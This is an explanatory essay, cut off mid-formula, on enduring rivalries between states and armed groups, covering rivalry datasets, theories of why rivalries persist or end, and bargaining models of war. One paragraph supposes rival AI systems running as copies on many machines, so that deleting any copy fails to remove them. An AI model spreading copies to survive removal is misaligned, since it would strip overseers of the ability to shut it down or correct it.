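# Enduring rivalries between actors that cannot eliminate each other, and what they suggest about rival AI systems

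## What it means for rivals to be unable to eliminate each other

Some opponents fight, threaten and arm against each other for decades although neither can remove the other. India and Pakistan, for example, became independent in 1947 and soon went to war over Kashmir, a princely state whose ruler had hesitated over which country to join. When the war stopped, each side kept the territory it held. Pakistani forces probed across the dividing line in 1965 and 1999, and both times heavier fighting followed without settling who should own Kashmir.

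Such fighting is hard to explain as a way of getting something. It kills people, costs money and can hold back a whole economy. Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson's *Strategic Rivalries in World Politics* attributes part of Pakistan's economic weakness to half a century of competition with a much larger neighbour. After several rounds, each government also has good reason to expect the next one to end roughly where the last one did. If both expect the same result, they could agree to it without fighting. Yet some pairs keep fighting for generations, under leaders born after the quarrel began.

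Rivalries endure partly because neither side manages to eliminate the other. That failure has several causes, which can disappear in different ways.

### Terms

Elimination means permanently removing an opponent as an actor able to contest the disputed issue. Rome eliminated Carthage in 146 BC. The nearest concept in political science is state death, which *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen 2012) defines as the formal loss of control over foreign policy. The two often coincide, but a state can die without its people giving up the contest. Poland's neighbours divided the last of its territory in 1795, and a Polish state returned in 1918. An actor can also be eliminated without any recognized state dying, as when the Sri Lankan army destroyed the Tamil Tigers, a separatist organization, in 2009. *How States Die* (Lemke) brings the two concepts closer by counting "territorial contenders",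 political entities that control a populated territory without diplomatic recognition.

A militarized dispute is an episode in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. One example is the 1991 crisis between Peru and Ecuador over their jungle border, which stopped short of war partly because outsiders mediated. Two states have an enduring rivalry when they have repeated militarized disputes over a long period. *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, by Diehl and Goertz, provides the most widely used definition, which requires at least six disputes over at least twenty years. India and Pakistan easily meet it, but only 63 of the 1,166 rivalries listed in the book do.

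Other researchers define rivalry by what leaders believe. A strategic rivalry is a pair of states whose leaders regard each other as threatening competitors and enemies, whether or not the states have clashed. The United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War are the standard example. A strategic rivalry requires both competition and threat. France and West Germany competed for leadership in Europe after 1955, but neither expected the other to attack, so Colaresi and colleagues do not call them strategic rivals. They leave out Israel and Lebanon for the opposite reason, since Israeli leaders have feared attacks launched from Lebanese soil but have not worried much about the Lebanese army.

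The choice between the two definitions affects what a study can find. Thompson (1995) argued for identifying rivals by the perceptions of decision-makers. The main reason, given in his later book with Colaresi and Rasler, is that researchers who list a pair only after its sixth clash cannot use that list to study how the rivalry formed. But Thompson's approach requires researchers to judge what leaders thought, which is harder to check than whether shots were fired. Under both definitions, a few pairs do much of the fighting. *Defining and identifying strategic rivalries in world politics* (2008) counts 58 of the 75 wars since 1816 in which strategic rivals faced each other.

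Both definitions cover only states, but many long conflicts involve an armed organization that is not a state. An insurgency is an armed campaign by such an organization against a government, like the Taliban's campaign against the Afghan government after 2001. Some pairs fit none of these labels, such as Israel and Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed movement that has fought Israel across the border for decades.

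A frozen conflict is one in which large-scale fighting has stopped but the dispute over territory or status is unsettled, as in Cyprus, which has been divided since 1974. Journalists tend to use the term loosely; the German broadcaster DW applies it wherever armed conflict has ended without a peace treaty. *The Frozen Conflict Dataset*, by Klosek, Bahenský and colleagues, uses a stricter definition, in which the core issue must still be open and prominent in domestic politics and a return to violence must be a real possibility. It lists 42 such conflicts between 1946 and 2011. They were less permanent than the word "frozen" suggests, since 19 of the 42 had ended by 2011. Most of the 19 ended peacefully or faded away, and four ended in renewed violence, counting the American and British conflicts with Iraq, which both ended with the invasion of 2003, as two.

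Bounded conflict is hostility that recurs but stays below a level both sides could reach. North Korea has repeatedly sent raiding parties into the South since the armistice of 1953, and none of the raids has restarted the war, although both countries keep large armies ready for one. *The Dialectics and Economics of Peace* (Boulding and Boulding, 1990) describes a continuum of ways to manage conflict, which runs from destroying the other side through threat, arbitration, mediation and negotiation to processes that bind the parties together. Rivals in a bounded conflict mostly rely on threats and sometimes negotiate, but they stop short of trying to destroy each other. Their reasons for stopping short vary considerably from pair to pair.

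### Why elimination fails

Often a rival cannot eliminate its opponent because the opponent is too strong, too far away or too well hidden. The Sri Lankan government fought the Tamil Tigers for a quarter of a century. It wanted to destroy them throughout, but for most of that time it could not. Then the Tigers' eastern commander broke away in 2004, the navy sank ships that carried their weapons, and a much larger army overran their last territory in 2009. This kind of inability lasts only as long as the balance of strength that causes it. A new weapon, a split in the opponent's ranks or an economic collapse can end it, sometimes within a few years.

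In other pairs, one side could destroy the other but would suffer unacceptable losses in doing so. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, because the victim can still retaliate, and a weaker state may acquire them for that purpose. Colaresi and colleagues report the common view that Pakistan decided to build a bomb after India defeated it in 1971, because it needed an equalizer. The bomb made an Indian attempt to destroy Pakistan close to unthinkable. But the two still fought in Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, so rivals that are deterred from destroying each other can still fight a good deal on a smaller scale.

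Whether eliminating a rival is worth the burden also depends on judgement, which can change even when the military balance has not. In 1991 an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait and could have gone on to Baghdad. President George H. W. Bush stopped, in part because he thought occupying Iraq would be too great a burden. Twelve years later, after the attacks of September 2001, his son's government weighed the same step differently and removed the Iraqi regime. The following years showed that Iraq had not become easier to occupy.

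An outside power may also prevent elimination, sometimes as a patron, which arms, funds or protects one side. In Korea in 1950, the North nearly conquered the South before American intervention stopped it, and a few months later the South and its allies nearly conquered the North before Chinese intervention stopped them. Protection can also extend to states in general. Fazal notes in *State Death* that about half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist. States have rarely disappeared since 1945, however, and Fazal attributes much of this change to a norm against conquest that the United States has upheld. Before that norm took hold, buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were in the most danger.

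The norm's effect is hard to separate from that of other changes at about the same time, such as the arrival of nuclear weapons. But Iraq's annexation of Kuwait in 1990 shows how the norm works. Iraq had the means to eliminate Kuwait and accepted the consequences of doing so, and Kuwait ceased to function as a state for some months until foreign armies restored it. A country that survives this way depends on the decisions of other governments, which may have reasons unrelated to the dispute. Fazal warns that a shift in American power or preferences could make violent state death common again.

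Some opponents lose and then re-form. In late 2001 American forces and their Afghan allies drove the Taliban from Kabul within weeks. No patron saved the Taliban government, and the attackers considered their losses small. But its leaders and many of its fighters escaped, a number of them to Pakistan, where they rebuilt the organization, and in August 2021 they took Kabul again. The attackers had removed a government but left most of what could produce another one: experienced commanders, recruits, money and a refuge across the border. An organization stops re-forming when these run out or when its members come to prefer some other life. A defeated organization may be quiet for years whether it is finished or regrouping, so it is hard to tell which from outside, and the usual mistake is to declare victory too early.

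### When neither side wants elimination

Two states can also clash for generations and both survive because neither ever set out to destroy the other, which to an observer looks much the same as being unable to. Peru and Ecuador disputed their boundary from the 1820s and went to war over it in 1941 and again in 1995, when between 500 and 1,500 people died. Peru was stronger throughout. Its troops occupied a province in southern Ecuador in 1941, but they went home after a treaty the next year. Peru wanted a definite border and Ecuador wanted access to the Amazon basin, and the agreement they reached by the end of the 1990s gave each of them roughly that. Two governments that each claim to be the only lawful ruler of the same country cannot make a comparable bargain.

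Leaders' stated aims are poor evidence of whether they want to eliminate a rival. Both Korean governments have long professed a wish to reunify the peninsula, yet Colaresi and colleagues, writing in the 2000s, observed that a sudden collapse of the Northern regime worried the South more than its survival did, because the South would have to deal with the consequences. How a side acts is better evidence, especially when it has a real chance to destroy its opponent. Such chances are rare where the obstacles are strongest, so for many rivalries it is unclear whether restraint comes from inability or lack of interest.

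Aims can also change. Colaresi and colleagues describe four rivalries at the start of their book, and in each they found that past clashes influenced how leaders interpreted new events, so that even harmless moves looked like preparations for an attack. A government that never wanted to destroy its neighbour may begin to want this once it believes the neighbour is planning to destroy it.

### Why the causes need separating

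Whether a rival that has survived for seventy years can be expected to keep surviving depends on why it has survived. If its enemy lacks the means to eliminate it, the balance of forces is the main thing to watch. If a patron protects it, elections and budget debates in the patron's country may be better indicators than the number of tanks. A remedy that suits one cause can be useless for another. An arms agreement may preserve a balance of forces, but it does little about an organization that can rebuild itself with rifles and a friendly border.

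Several causes can also protect a rival at once, so it may survive the loss of one. In Korea, an attacker has faced American troops in the South, the prospect of ruinous destruction on both sides, and more recently a nuclear-armed North. In other rivalries, there is only one such cause. A territory that depends wholly on one patron for its safety may look as secure as South Korea for thirty years, then fall in days if the patron withdraws.

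The problem also arises for AI systems, because they are software and can be copied. If copies of a system run on many machines, the system may survive the deletion of any one copy, and whoever tried to remove it might never know whether they had deleted the last one. Rival AI systems are systems, or groups of copies, that pursue incompatible goals against each other. Two such rivals might each be able to damage the other but not eliminate it. Nobody has observed a long rivalry of this kind. The available evidence is a long record of conflict between people and a short record of clashes between programs, most of them far simpler than current AI systems. Each record applies to rival AI systems only under certain conditions.

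We can compare conflicts as different as Korea's and Colombia's by asking what prevents elimination, what keeps the conflict limited, and what changes or ends it. The first answer may differ for the two sides. Ecuador was too weak to destroy Peru, which had no wish to destroy Ecuador. The second question is separate from the first because opponents who cannot destroy each other may still fight with nearly everything they have, as Iran and Iraq did from 1980 to 1988. On the third question, *How Rivalries End* opens with the Cold War, which most analysts and officials assumed was permanent for some forty years, and whose end surprised many of the people involved.

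## What two centuries of data show about long rivalries

In statistical studies of rivalry, researchers first decide which pairs of states count as rivals and when each rivalry began and ended. They then compare rivals with other pairs of states, or rivalries that ended with those that continued. Their lists of rivalries differ a good deal, and some well-known findings depend on which list is used.

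### How researchers build the lists

Diehl and Goertz used the Correlates of War project's records of wars and smaller clashes between states since 1816. The records give the dates, participants and level of force for each militarized dispute. Diehl and Goertz grouped disputes between the same two states that fell close together in time, which produced 1,166 rivalries. About three-quarters of these were isolated conflicts, in which a pair clashed once or twice and then stopped. Most of the others were "proto-rivalries", which lasted longer but did not qualify as enduring rivalries.

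Klein, Goertz and Diehl (2006), in *The New Rivalry Dataset*, extended the record to 2001 and required disputes to be linked as well as close in time, so that two unrelated quarrels between the same states would not count as one rivalry. The new list has 290 rivalries, 115 of them enduring. The nine added years can explain only a small part of the rise from 63, so most of it must come from changes in the rules and in the underlying dispute records.

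Thompson instead uses diplomatic histories to identify strategic rivalries. He dates each rivalry from when officials on each side began to see the other as a threatening competitor to when they stopped. Thompson and Dreyer's *Handbook of International Rivalries* (2012) applies this method to rivalries since 1494 and records what each pair competed over. Territory was the main issue in 45 percent of the rivalries and relative influence in another 33 percent. The longest, between Austria and France, lasted until 1918.

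| List | Period | What qualifies a pair | Rivalries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diehl and Goertz | 1816–1992 | Disputes close together in time | 1,166 (63 enduring) |
| Klein and colleagues | 1816–2001 | Linked disputes close together in time | 290 (115 enduring) |
| Colaresi and colleagues | 1816–2000 | Leaders' perceptions | 173 |
| Thompson and Dreyer | 1494–2010 | Leaders' perceptions | 197 |

Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson compared six lists, including their own, and found only 23 rivalries common to all of them. Cox (2010), in *Why Enduring Rivalries Do—or Don’t—End*, repeats this figure and notes that the number of rivalries can range from 34 to 290 depending on the rules. A list of 34 can share at most 34 cases with any other, so the overlap is larger than a comparison of 23 with 290 suggests. Israel and Egypt are on all six lists, as are Peru and Ecuador. The lists differ mostly on weaker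 or more lopsided cases. The United States occupied Haiti and clashed with it often enough for Klein and colleagues to include the pair, but Thompson's approach leaves it out because American leaders never saw Haiti as a threat.

### How much of the fighting rivals do

Enduring rivalries make up about five percent of the rivalries in Diehl and Goertz's data but account for roughly half of the wars. Nearly 60 percent of enduring rivals fought at least one war against each other, while about one in six isolated conflicts included a war.

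That last comparison may overstate the danger of rivalry, because enduring rivals have by definition had at least six disputes, each of which could have led to war. Suppose every dispute between any two states had a one-in-eight chance of becoming a war. A pair with one dispute would have a 12.5 percent chance of going to war, while a pair with six would have a chance of 1 − (7/8)⁶, or about 55 percent, even though each dispute was equally dangerous. To show that rivalry itself raises the risk, a study has to compare individual disputes or individual years, and account for what else the rivals have in common.

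Most wars between rivals also happen at or near the start of the rivalry, according to Klein and colleagues. India and Pakistan were at war within months of independence, Israel and its neighbours within a day of Israel's independence, and the two Koreas within two years of becoming separate states. This timing fits poorly with the idea that rivals work their way up from small clashes to large ones. It fits better with the idea that an early war fails to settle the dispute and leaves two hostile governments facing each other. Rivals that fight early can also fight again, as Egypt and Israel did in 1956, 1967 and 1973 after their first war in 1948.

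### Lock-in or gradual growth

Diehl and Goertz explain this pattern with a model borrowed from evolutionary biology, punctuated equilibrium, in which species change little for long periods and then change quickly. On this view, rivalries form fast, often after a political shock such as a world war, a civil war or the creation of a new state. Within the first few disputes both governments settle on policies toward each other, and armies, budgets and public opinion adapt to those policies. After this "lock-in", hostility varies around a fairly constant level until another shock makes change possible.

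To test the model, Diehl and Goertz scored the severity of each dispute by the force used and the number of deaths, then looked for trends over each rivalry. Most enduring rivalries had no clear trend. Their scores varied around a level that Diehl and Goertz called the basic rivalry level. This level differs between pairs, so one pair may exchange threats for forty years while another repeatedly exchanges artillery fire.

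The evidence on shocks is less convincing. Diehl and Goertz found that nearly all the enduring rivalries began soon after a shock, but they counted many kinds of shock and allowed up to ten years for each to take effect. *Understanding Contemporary Interstate Rivalries* (Oh, 2013) examined sixteen rivalries that began after 1945 and found that their starting dates matched two of Diehl and Goertz's shock periods, the Second World War and the wave of decolonization from 1956 to 1962. Those two periods and the ten years after each cover almost every year from 1939 to 1972, so a rivalry that started on a random date in those decades would probably have matched as well.

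The shock theory fits the endings of rivalries less well than their beginnings. The end of the Cold War was as large a political shock as any since 1945, but Oh found no general connection between it and the end of the rivalries in his sample. Egypt and Israel had made peace ten years earlier, Chile and Argentina had settled in the mid-1980s, and the two Koreas remained rivals. Diehl and Goertz can fairly reply that they regard a shock as necessary but not sufficient for a rivalry to end. However, this makes the theory of little use for predicting which rivalry will end next.

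Paul Hensel's *An Evolutionary Approach to the Study of Interstate Rivalry* (1999) argues instead that what happens in each clash between two states changes the chance of another, so whether they become rivals is not settled at their first clash. A dispute that ends in stalemate leaves both sides dissatisfied and more suspicious, while a compromise may settle the issue. Hensel found that the more disputes a pair had already had, the more likely it was to have another, and that disputes over territory recurred more often than others.

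Hensel's account depends on governments learning from each clash, but learning need not make them more cautious. Maoz and Mor modelled rivalries as a series of games in which each state updates its beliefs about the other. *Learning and the Evolution of Enduring International Rivalries* (1999) found that learning does not necessarily promote peace, and that misperception does not necessarily prolong conflict. For instance, a state may correctly learn that its rival wants the territory and will fight for it again.

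The two accounts are partly compatible because their evidence measures different things. Diehl and Goertz looked at how severe disputes were, and Hensel looked at how likely another one was. Disputes could well become more likely while staying about equally severe. The accounts do disagree about the first few years. If rivalries become fixed early, a mediator who arrives after the fourth dispute is probably too late, but on Hensel's account there is still an opportunity to intervene at that point.

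### Whether clashes cause more clashes

Both accounts assume that earlier disputes affect later ones. Erik Gartzke and Michael Simon questioned this assumption in *Hot Hand* (1999). Some pairs of states may have lasting traits that make them likely to clash, such as a shared border, a valuable territory that both claim, or similar military strength. Such a pair would have many disputes even if each dispute had no effect on the next. Even if all pairs were identical, chance would give some of them long runs of disputes. A researcher who picked out the pairs with the most disputes and called them rivals would not have explained why those pairs had so many.

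Past disputes can seem to make further disputes more likely even when each pair of states has a fixed risk, as a made-up example shows. In a group of 1,000 pairs that have each had one dispute, 900 have a 30 percent chance of another after any dispute, and the other 100 have a 90 percent chance. These chances never change. Of all 1,000 pairs, 36 percent will have a second dispute. Only about 73 pairs will reach a fifth, some 66 of them from the high-risk group, and 84 percent of those 73 will go on to a sixth. The risk appears to have more than doubled with experience, although no pair has become more hostile. Hensel's finding that disputes become more likely with each repetition is what we would expect to see if pairs differed only in fixed risks like these.

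The title of Gartzke and Simon's article refers to basketball. Fans believe that a player who has just scored several times has a "hot hand" and is more likely to score again, but a famous 1985 study found no evidence for this in players' records. However, the study compared players' shots after a streak with a benchmark that was too high, so it could miss real streaks. For example, if you flip a fair coin three times and calculate the proportion of flips following a head that are also heads, the average over all the sequences in which a head is followed by another flip is 5/12, not 1/2. The flaw weakens the analogy more than the argument, since the problem of fixed traits does not depend on basketball.

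Colaresi and Thompson replied in *Hot Spots or Hot Hands?* (2002). They used a separate record of international crises and controlled for several traits that might explain why some pairs keep clashing, such as geography, relative power and type of government. Earlier crises still raised the chance of another crisis, and of one that ended in war. This is the right kind of test, but it can only rule out traits that somebody has measured. For example, two governments may value the same piece of land for a century, and it is hard to measure how much they value it.

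Some rivalries have ended even though the rivals remained neighbors. France and Germany have shared a border throughout modern Germany's history, and Egypt and Israel are as close to each other as they were in 1967. If permanent features of these pairs were enough to produce repeated disputes, the disputes should have continued. Something changeable must also have mattered, perhaps the type of government, the issue in dispute or what each side believed about the other. Gartzke and Simon's argument could still hold in a weaker form, in which slow-moving conditions cause most of the disputes and the clashes themselves have little effect. The records of disputes probably cannot settle how much each contributes, because the pairs with the longest histories of fighting also tend to have the most to fight over.

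### What ends a rivalry

To study why rivalries end, researchers must first decide when one has ended. Those who work from dispute records usually require ten to fifteen years without a dispute, a rule that Oh describes as highly arbitrary. Thailand and Cambodia, for example, clashed around Preah Vihear, a temple on their border, from 2008 to 2011, and serious fighting broke out again in July 2025. If no lesser dispute occurred in between, their rivalry ended and resumed under a ten-year rule but never ended under a fifteen-year rule.

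Bennett (1997), in *Measuring Rivalry Termination, 1816-1992*, objected that a quiet period doesn't show whether the states have settled what they were fighting over. Bennett therefore counted a rivalry as over only when disputes had stopped and there was a public sign of settlement, such as a treaty or an official statement renouncing a claim. This changed many of the end dates, some by a lot. When Bennett ran the same statistical model of termination with the new dates, the results changed too. A factor that appears to end rivalries when the end dates rely on quiet periods alone may therefore be connected only with a pause in disputes.

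A year later, Bennett tested the main explanations against each other in *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration* (1998). The study estimates the hazard rate of 63 enduring rivalries, which is the chance that a rivalry ends at a given time if it has lasted until then. In its Weibull model, the hazard at time *t* is λ*pt*^(*p*−1). Here λ sets the overall level of the hazard and depends on conditions such as democracy or a change of regime, while *p* determines how the hazard changes with age. If *p* is 1, age has no effect. If *p* is 2, a rivalry in its fortieth year is twice as likely to end that year as one in its twentieth.

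Bennett found that domestic politics and the importance of the disputed issue were the most likely causes of a rivalry's end. The results for political shocks and for security concerns, such as a new common enemy, depended on how the study measured these factors, which is another reason to be cautious about the punctuated equilibrium model. Some causes also seemed to have different effects before and after the Second World War.

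The same study found that rivalries become more likely to end as they get older. Counting from a pair's first dispute could produce this result by itself, because a pair needs many years of disputes to be listed, so no listed rivalry can end in its early years. Cox notes, however, that Bennett started counting only once a pair had had the required number of disputes. The true effect may be larger than the estimate, because the rivalries that are easiest to settle tend to end first, leaving the stubborn ones among the older rivalries. So the long survival of a rivalry is poor evidence that it will last much longer, although its rising chance of ending can still be small in any one year.

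Democracy is the domestic factor with the clearest pattern. *The Democratic Peace and Rivalries* reports only one enduring rivalry between two states that were democracies throughout. Oh points out that Chile and Argentina, and later Peru and Ecuador, ended their rivalries during the wave of democratization that began in the 1970s. But India, Pakistan, Greece and Turkey were part of the same wave, and their disputes continued. Peace may also make democracy easier, since a government without an enemy at the border has less excuse for military rule.

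Cox argues that a rivalry can end only after a government has failed badly both at home and abroad, because the double failure discredits hard-liners and strengthens those who would negotiate. Failure in only one of these areas is usually not enough to remove the hard-liners. He tested this on two pairs of cases, in each of which a country ended one rivalry but not another. Egypt lost the 1967 war while its economy was in trouble, and President Nasser removed hard-line opponents from the government. Israel did not respond until the 1973 war, which it won after an alarming start while facing economic problems of its own. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979.

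Syria lost the same war in 1967, and there too a more moderate leader, Hafiz al-Asad, defeated a radical rival. But Syria and Israel agreed only to separate their armies, in 1974. That agreement lasted until December 2024, when the government of Asad's son fell and Israeli troops moved into the buffer zone. Cox concludes that double failure is necessary for a rivalry to end but does not guarantee it, because the two sides may still want incompatible things. Four cases are too few to establish that double failure is necessary, but they show why a statistical model can find a link between regime change and peace and still be wrong about a particular country.

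### Rivals in cyberspace

In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11* (2014), Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found cyber operations between only 20 of 126 pairs of active rivals. Many officials had expected rivals to use cyberattacks freely, since they were a new way to hurt each other without sending troops across a border. Valeriano and Maness took the pairs from the existing lists and searched public sources for operations that one government had carried out against the other. They found 110 incidents, which they grouped into 45 disputes.

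Most of the incidents did little damage. Governments defaced websites, blocked access to them or stole information, usually targeting rivals in their own region. One of the worst cases was Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Iran did not respond with open war. Valeriano and Maness describe the general pattern as restraint. They suggest that governments fear escalation and harm to civilians, and are reluctant to release a tool that the victim can study and reuse.

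Public sources miss operations that the victim never noticed or chose to hide, so the true number must be higher. The undercount is probably worst for spying. An attack that shut down a country's power supply would be hard to hide, so the finding that very destructive incidents are rare is more reliable than the total count. It is less clear that restraint explains why they are rare. Destructive attacks are difficult to prepare, and a government that lacks the skill for one will look much the same as a government that has decided against it.

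Valeriano, Maness and Benjamin Jensen counted 192 cyber operations between rivals from 2000 to 2014 in *Cyber Strategy* (2018) and found that only a small fraction won any concession from the target. An updated dataset runs to 2020 and has more than 400 incidents. The increase partly reflects better reporting, but cyber operations have also become a routine part of many rivalries. They mostly add to hostility short of war and seldom change who is winning.

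### Fewer rivals, for a time

Rivalry between states has become less common over the long run. *Peace data* (2019) classifies relations between states from 1900 to 2015 on a five-step scale. From most to least hostile, the steps are severe rivalry, lesser rivalry, negative peace, warm peace and security community. States in negative peace are not fighting but are not friends, while members of a security community, such as Norway and Sweden today, no longer consider war with each other possible. Rivalries declined over the period and security communities increased. Oh's comparison suggests that the way rivalries end has also changed, since those that began after 1945 have mostly ended without violence, while earlier ones more often ended in war.

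The most dangerous pairs remained in 2015 despite the decline, and some have fought since. Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and India and Pakistan exchanged air and missile strikes for four days in May 2025. The scale also leaves out conflicts between governments and armed organizations, which are far more common than wars between states. *Conflict Trends* (Peace Research Institute Oslo, 2025) counted 61 armed conflicts involving at least one government in 2024, the most in any year since 1946, and most were within a single country.

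## Why opponents keep fighting when neither can win for good

Long-standing rivals could often avoid another war by agreeing in advance on its likely result. Political scientists and economists have built simple mathematical models to explain why they don't. In the best-known models, a war ends with one side beaten for good. Long-standing rivals rarely achieve that, which weakens some explanations for war.

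### The bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) imagined two states, A and B, dividing something worth 1, such as a territory. If they fight, A wins it all with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, A loses c_A from the fighting and B loses c_B, in the same units as the prize. A's expected gain from war is p − c_A, so A prefers any larger share without a war. B's is 1 − p − c_B, so B would rather leave A any share smaller than p + c_B than fight. Any division that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B is therefore better for both sides than war. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width is c_A + c_B, the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

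Fearon's illustration uses $100. Each side can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Such splits still exist when the sides are unequal. If one side, A, had a 90 percent chance of winning, it would insist on at least $70, and the other side would rather give up everything than fight, so both would prefer any split that gives A more than $70.

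Two sides may fail to agree on a deal within the range because they disagree about who would win. If each were certain of victory, each would demand at least $80 of the $100. Talking may not resolve the disagreement, because both gain by exaggerating their strength. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could hardly explain its confidence without revealing how it planned to fight.

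Disagreement about relative strength and resolve explains a first war between rivals better than later ones, because fighting shows each side what the other can do. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) quotes Fearon's observation that the two sides in an insurgency usually understand each other's strength and resolve after a few years. New weapons and new leaders can bring back some uncertainty, but probably not enough to account for fifty years of hostility.

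Powell points out that two sides could draw lots for a prize that seems impossible to divide, such as a holy site, with the same odds as a war would give them and none of the damage. But whoever lost the draw could refuse to hand the site over.

### Promises a stronger rival would break

A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit both sides but at least one will later have reason to break it. The problem is worst when power is shifting. In 1914 German and Austrian leaders expected Russia to grow much stronger. Russia might have promised not to interfere with Austria in the Balkans, but Fearon argues that such a promise was not worth proposing, since a stronger Russia would have pushed harder there anyway. A preventive war is one started by a side that expects to be weaker later. In Fearon's account, a declining state can have reason to start one even if it does not expect an attack,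 because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime.

Powell turned this into a general condition. Let M₁(t) and M₂(t) be what the rising and declining sides can each expect from fighting at time t, let B be the value of everything they have to divide, now and in future, and let δ be the weight they give to the next period compared with this one. War follows if

δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

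If the rising side gains more strength by waiting one period than the two sides together save by not fighting, it cannot credibly promise enough to keep its opponent from attacking.

A large advantage from striking first creates the same problem, because a side that holds back lets its opponent attack first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of revenge cannot restrain them, because the victim would be dead. Rivals that cannot eliminate each other have more reason to hold back, because the victim of a surprise attack survives and can retaliate.

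Land can also shift power if it has military value. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use them to press for more. The two countries then fought a war that both had wanted to avoid.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Two sides divide one unit of value every period. A unit next period is worth 0.9 of a unit today, so one unit every period forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The declining side has a 0.7 chance of winning a war now and a 0.3 chance from the next period on. Fighting destroys a share c of the value fought over. As in Fearon's model, the rising side sets the terms in later periods and leaves the declining side only what it could get by fighting.

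Suppose first that victory is permanent and c is 0.4. Fighting now gives the declining side 0.7 × 0.6 × 10 = 4.2. If it waits, it gets at most the whole unit this period. From the next period, fighting is worth only 0.3 × 0.6 × 10 = 1.8 to it, or 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 2.62, so the declining side fights even though war destroys two-fifths of everything.

Suppose instead that victory lasts only three periods, after which the loser returns. Three periods of the whole prize are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, so the war yields the declining side 0.7 × 0.6 × 2.71 = 1.14 over those periods. After that, its war value is 1.8, whoever won and whether the two sides then settle or fight again every three periods. Because that value starts three periods from now, it is worth 0.9³ × 1.8 = 1.31 today. Fighting yields 2.45 in total, less than the 2.62 from waiting, so the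 declining side waits.

Lowering c, the loss from fighting, to 0.2 reverses the decision. A three-period victory yields 0.7 × 0.8 × 2.71 = 1.52. The value of a later war rises to 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.4, which adds 0.9³ × 2.4 = 1.75 and brings the total value of fighting now to 3.27. Waiting yields 1 + 0.9 × 2.4 = 3.16, so the declining side fights even though both sides know its gain will not last.

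| Share destroyed | Victory lasts | Fighting yields | Waiting yields | Declining side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | For ever | 4.20 | 2.62 | Fights |
| 0.4 | Three periods | 2.45 | 2.62 | Waits |
| 0.2 | For ever | 5.60 | 3.16 | Fights |
| 0.2 | Three periods | 3.27 | 3.16 | Fights |

With these odds, a permanent victory is worth fighting for unless war destroys more than about 77 percent of the value. For a victory that lasts three periods, the limit is about 28 percent. So rivals who can't win for good lose their reason to fight very destructive wars, but not wars that destroy little. This resembles the stability–instability paradox, the claim that when all-out war is too destructive for both sides, smaller attacks become safer and more frequent.

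But the margins are thin. With c at 0.4, a victory lasting four periods instead of three would yield 2.63, just enough to make fighting the better choice.

The result also depends heavily on who sets the later terms. In Powell's version of preventive war, the declining side makes the offers, so it only has to give the rising side what the rising side could get by fighting. When c is 0.4, that is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 of each later unit, and the declining side keeps 0.58. Waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5.8 = 6.22 to the declining side, more than the 4.2 from a permanent victory, so it doesn't fight. Powell's condition gives the same answer, since the rising side gains 0.9 × 4.2 − 1.8 = 1.98 by waiting, while peace saves 4. When c is 0.2, the gain is 2.64 and the saving is only 2, so the declining side fights for a permanent victory even though it would set the later terms.

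The example leaves out some ways of avoiding war. An outside power might guarantee the later terms, or the rising side might give up some of its new strength. Fearon notes that European states sometimes did this when they took territory by letting others make matching gains, a practice called "compensation". The example also assumes that both sides know the odds and suffer the same proportional damage, and that the loser returns on schedule.

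More importantly, the odds in the example shift only once, which can explain one war but not a rivalry. Repeated wars of this kind require power to keep shifting. A temporary victory can cause the next shift, because the winner is strongest just after the war and knows that the loser will recover. The winner then has a reason to strike again before the loser fully recovers.

### The cost of staying armed

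Even a stable balance of power can be expensive to maintain. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell uses the letter to introduce a model in which each side chooses how much to spend on its army. If both sides are very patient, at least one prefers war whenever war would destroy a smaller share of their combined resources than they jointly spend on arms. Suppose each side spends 10 percent of those combined resources on arms, and war would permanently destroy 15 percent. Their joint spending of 20 percent exceeds the loss from war, so at least one side would do better to attack, win and disarm.

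A winner that expects the loser back in a few years must stay armed or rearm, so it loses most of what it would have saved by disarming. The cost of arms can therefore explain why an actor tries to eliminate its opponent, but it does much less to explain why rivals fight again after giving up on that. For them, that cost is a better reason to limit arms than to fight. The United States never fought the war Eisenhower wrote about, and in 1972 it agreed with the Soviet Union to limit some nuclear weapons.

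### Fighting until peace becomes possible

If a commitment problem causes a war, it is not obvious why the war would stop before one side is destroyed. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2007) reports that 67 of 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended without total military victory. It explains these endings with a model in which two sides fight one battle at a time and can negotiate before each.

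Each battle uses up resources and has some chance of making one side collapse, and the other side then takes everything that remains. A side that attacks while its opponent is holding back runs no risk of collapse in that battle. Peace therefore lasts only if a surprise attack would lead to so much further fighting that the attacker would expect to lose more than it gained. When there is a lot to seize, even the threat of fighting to the end may not deter an attack. But each battle leaves less to seize, so the temptation to attack shrinks.

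Leventoğlu and Slantchev show that peace is impossible as long as

p²(T − 1) + (1 − p)ᵀ > 1,

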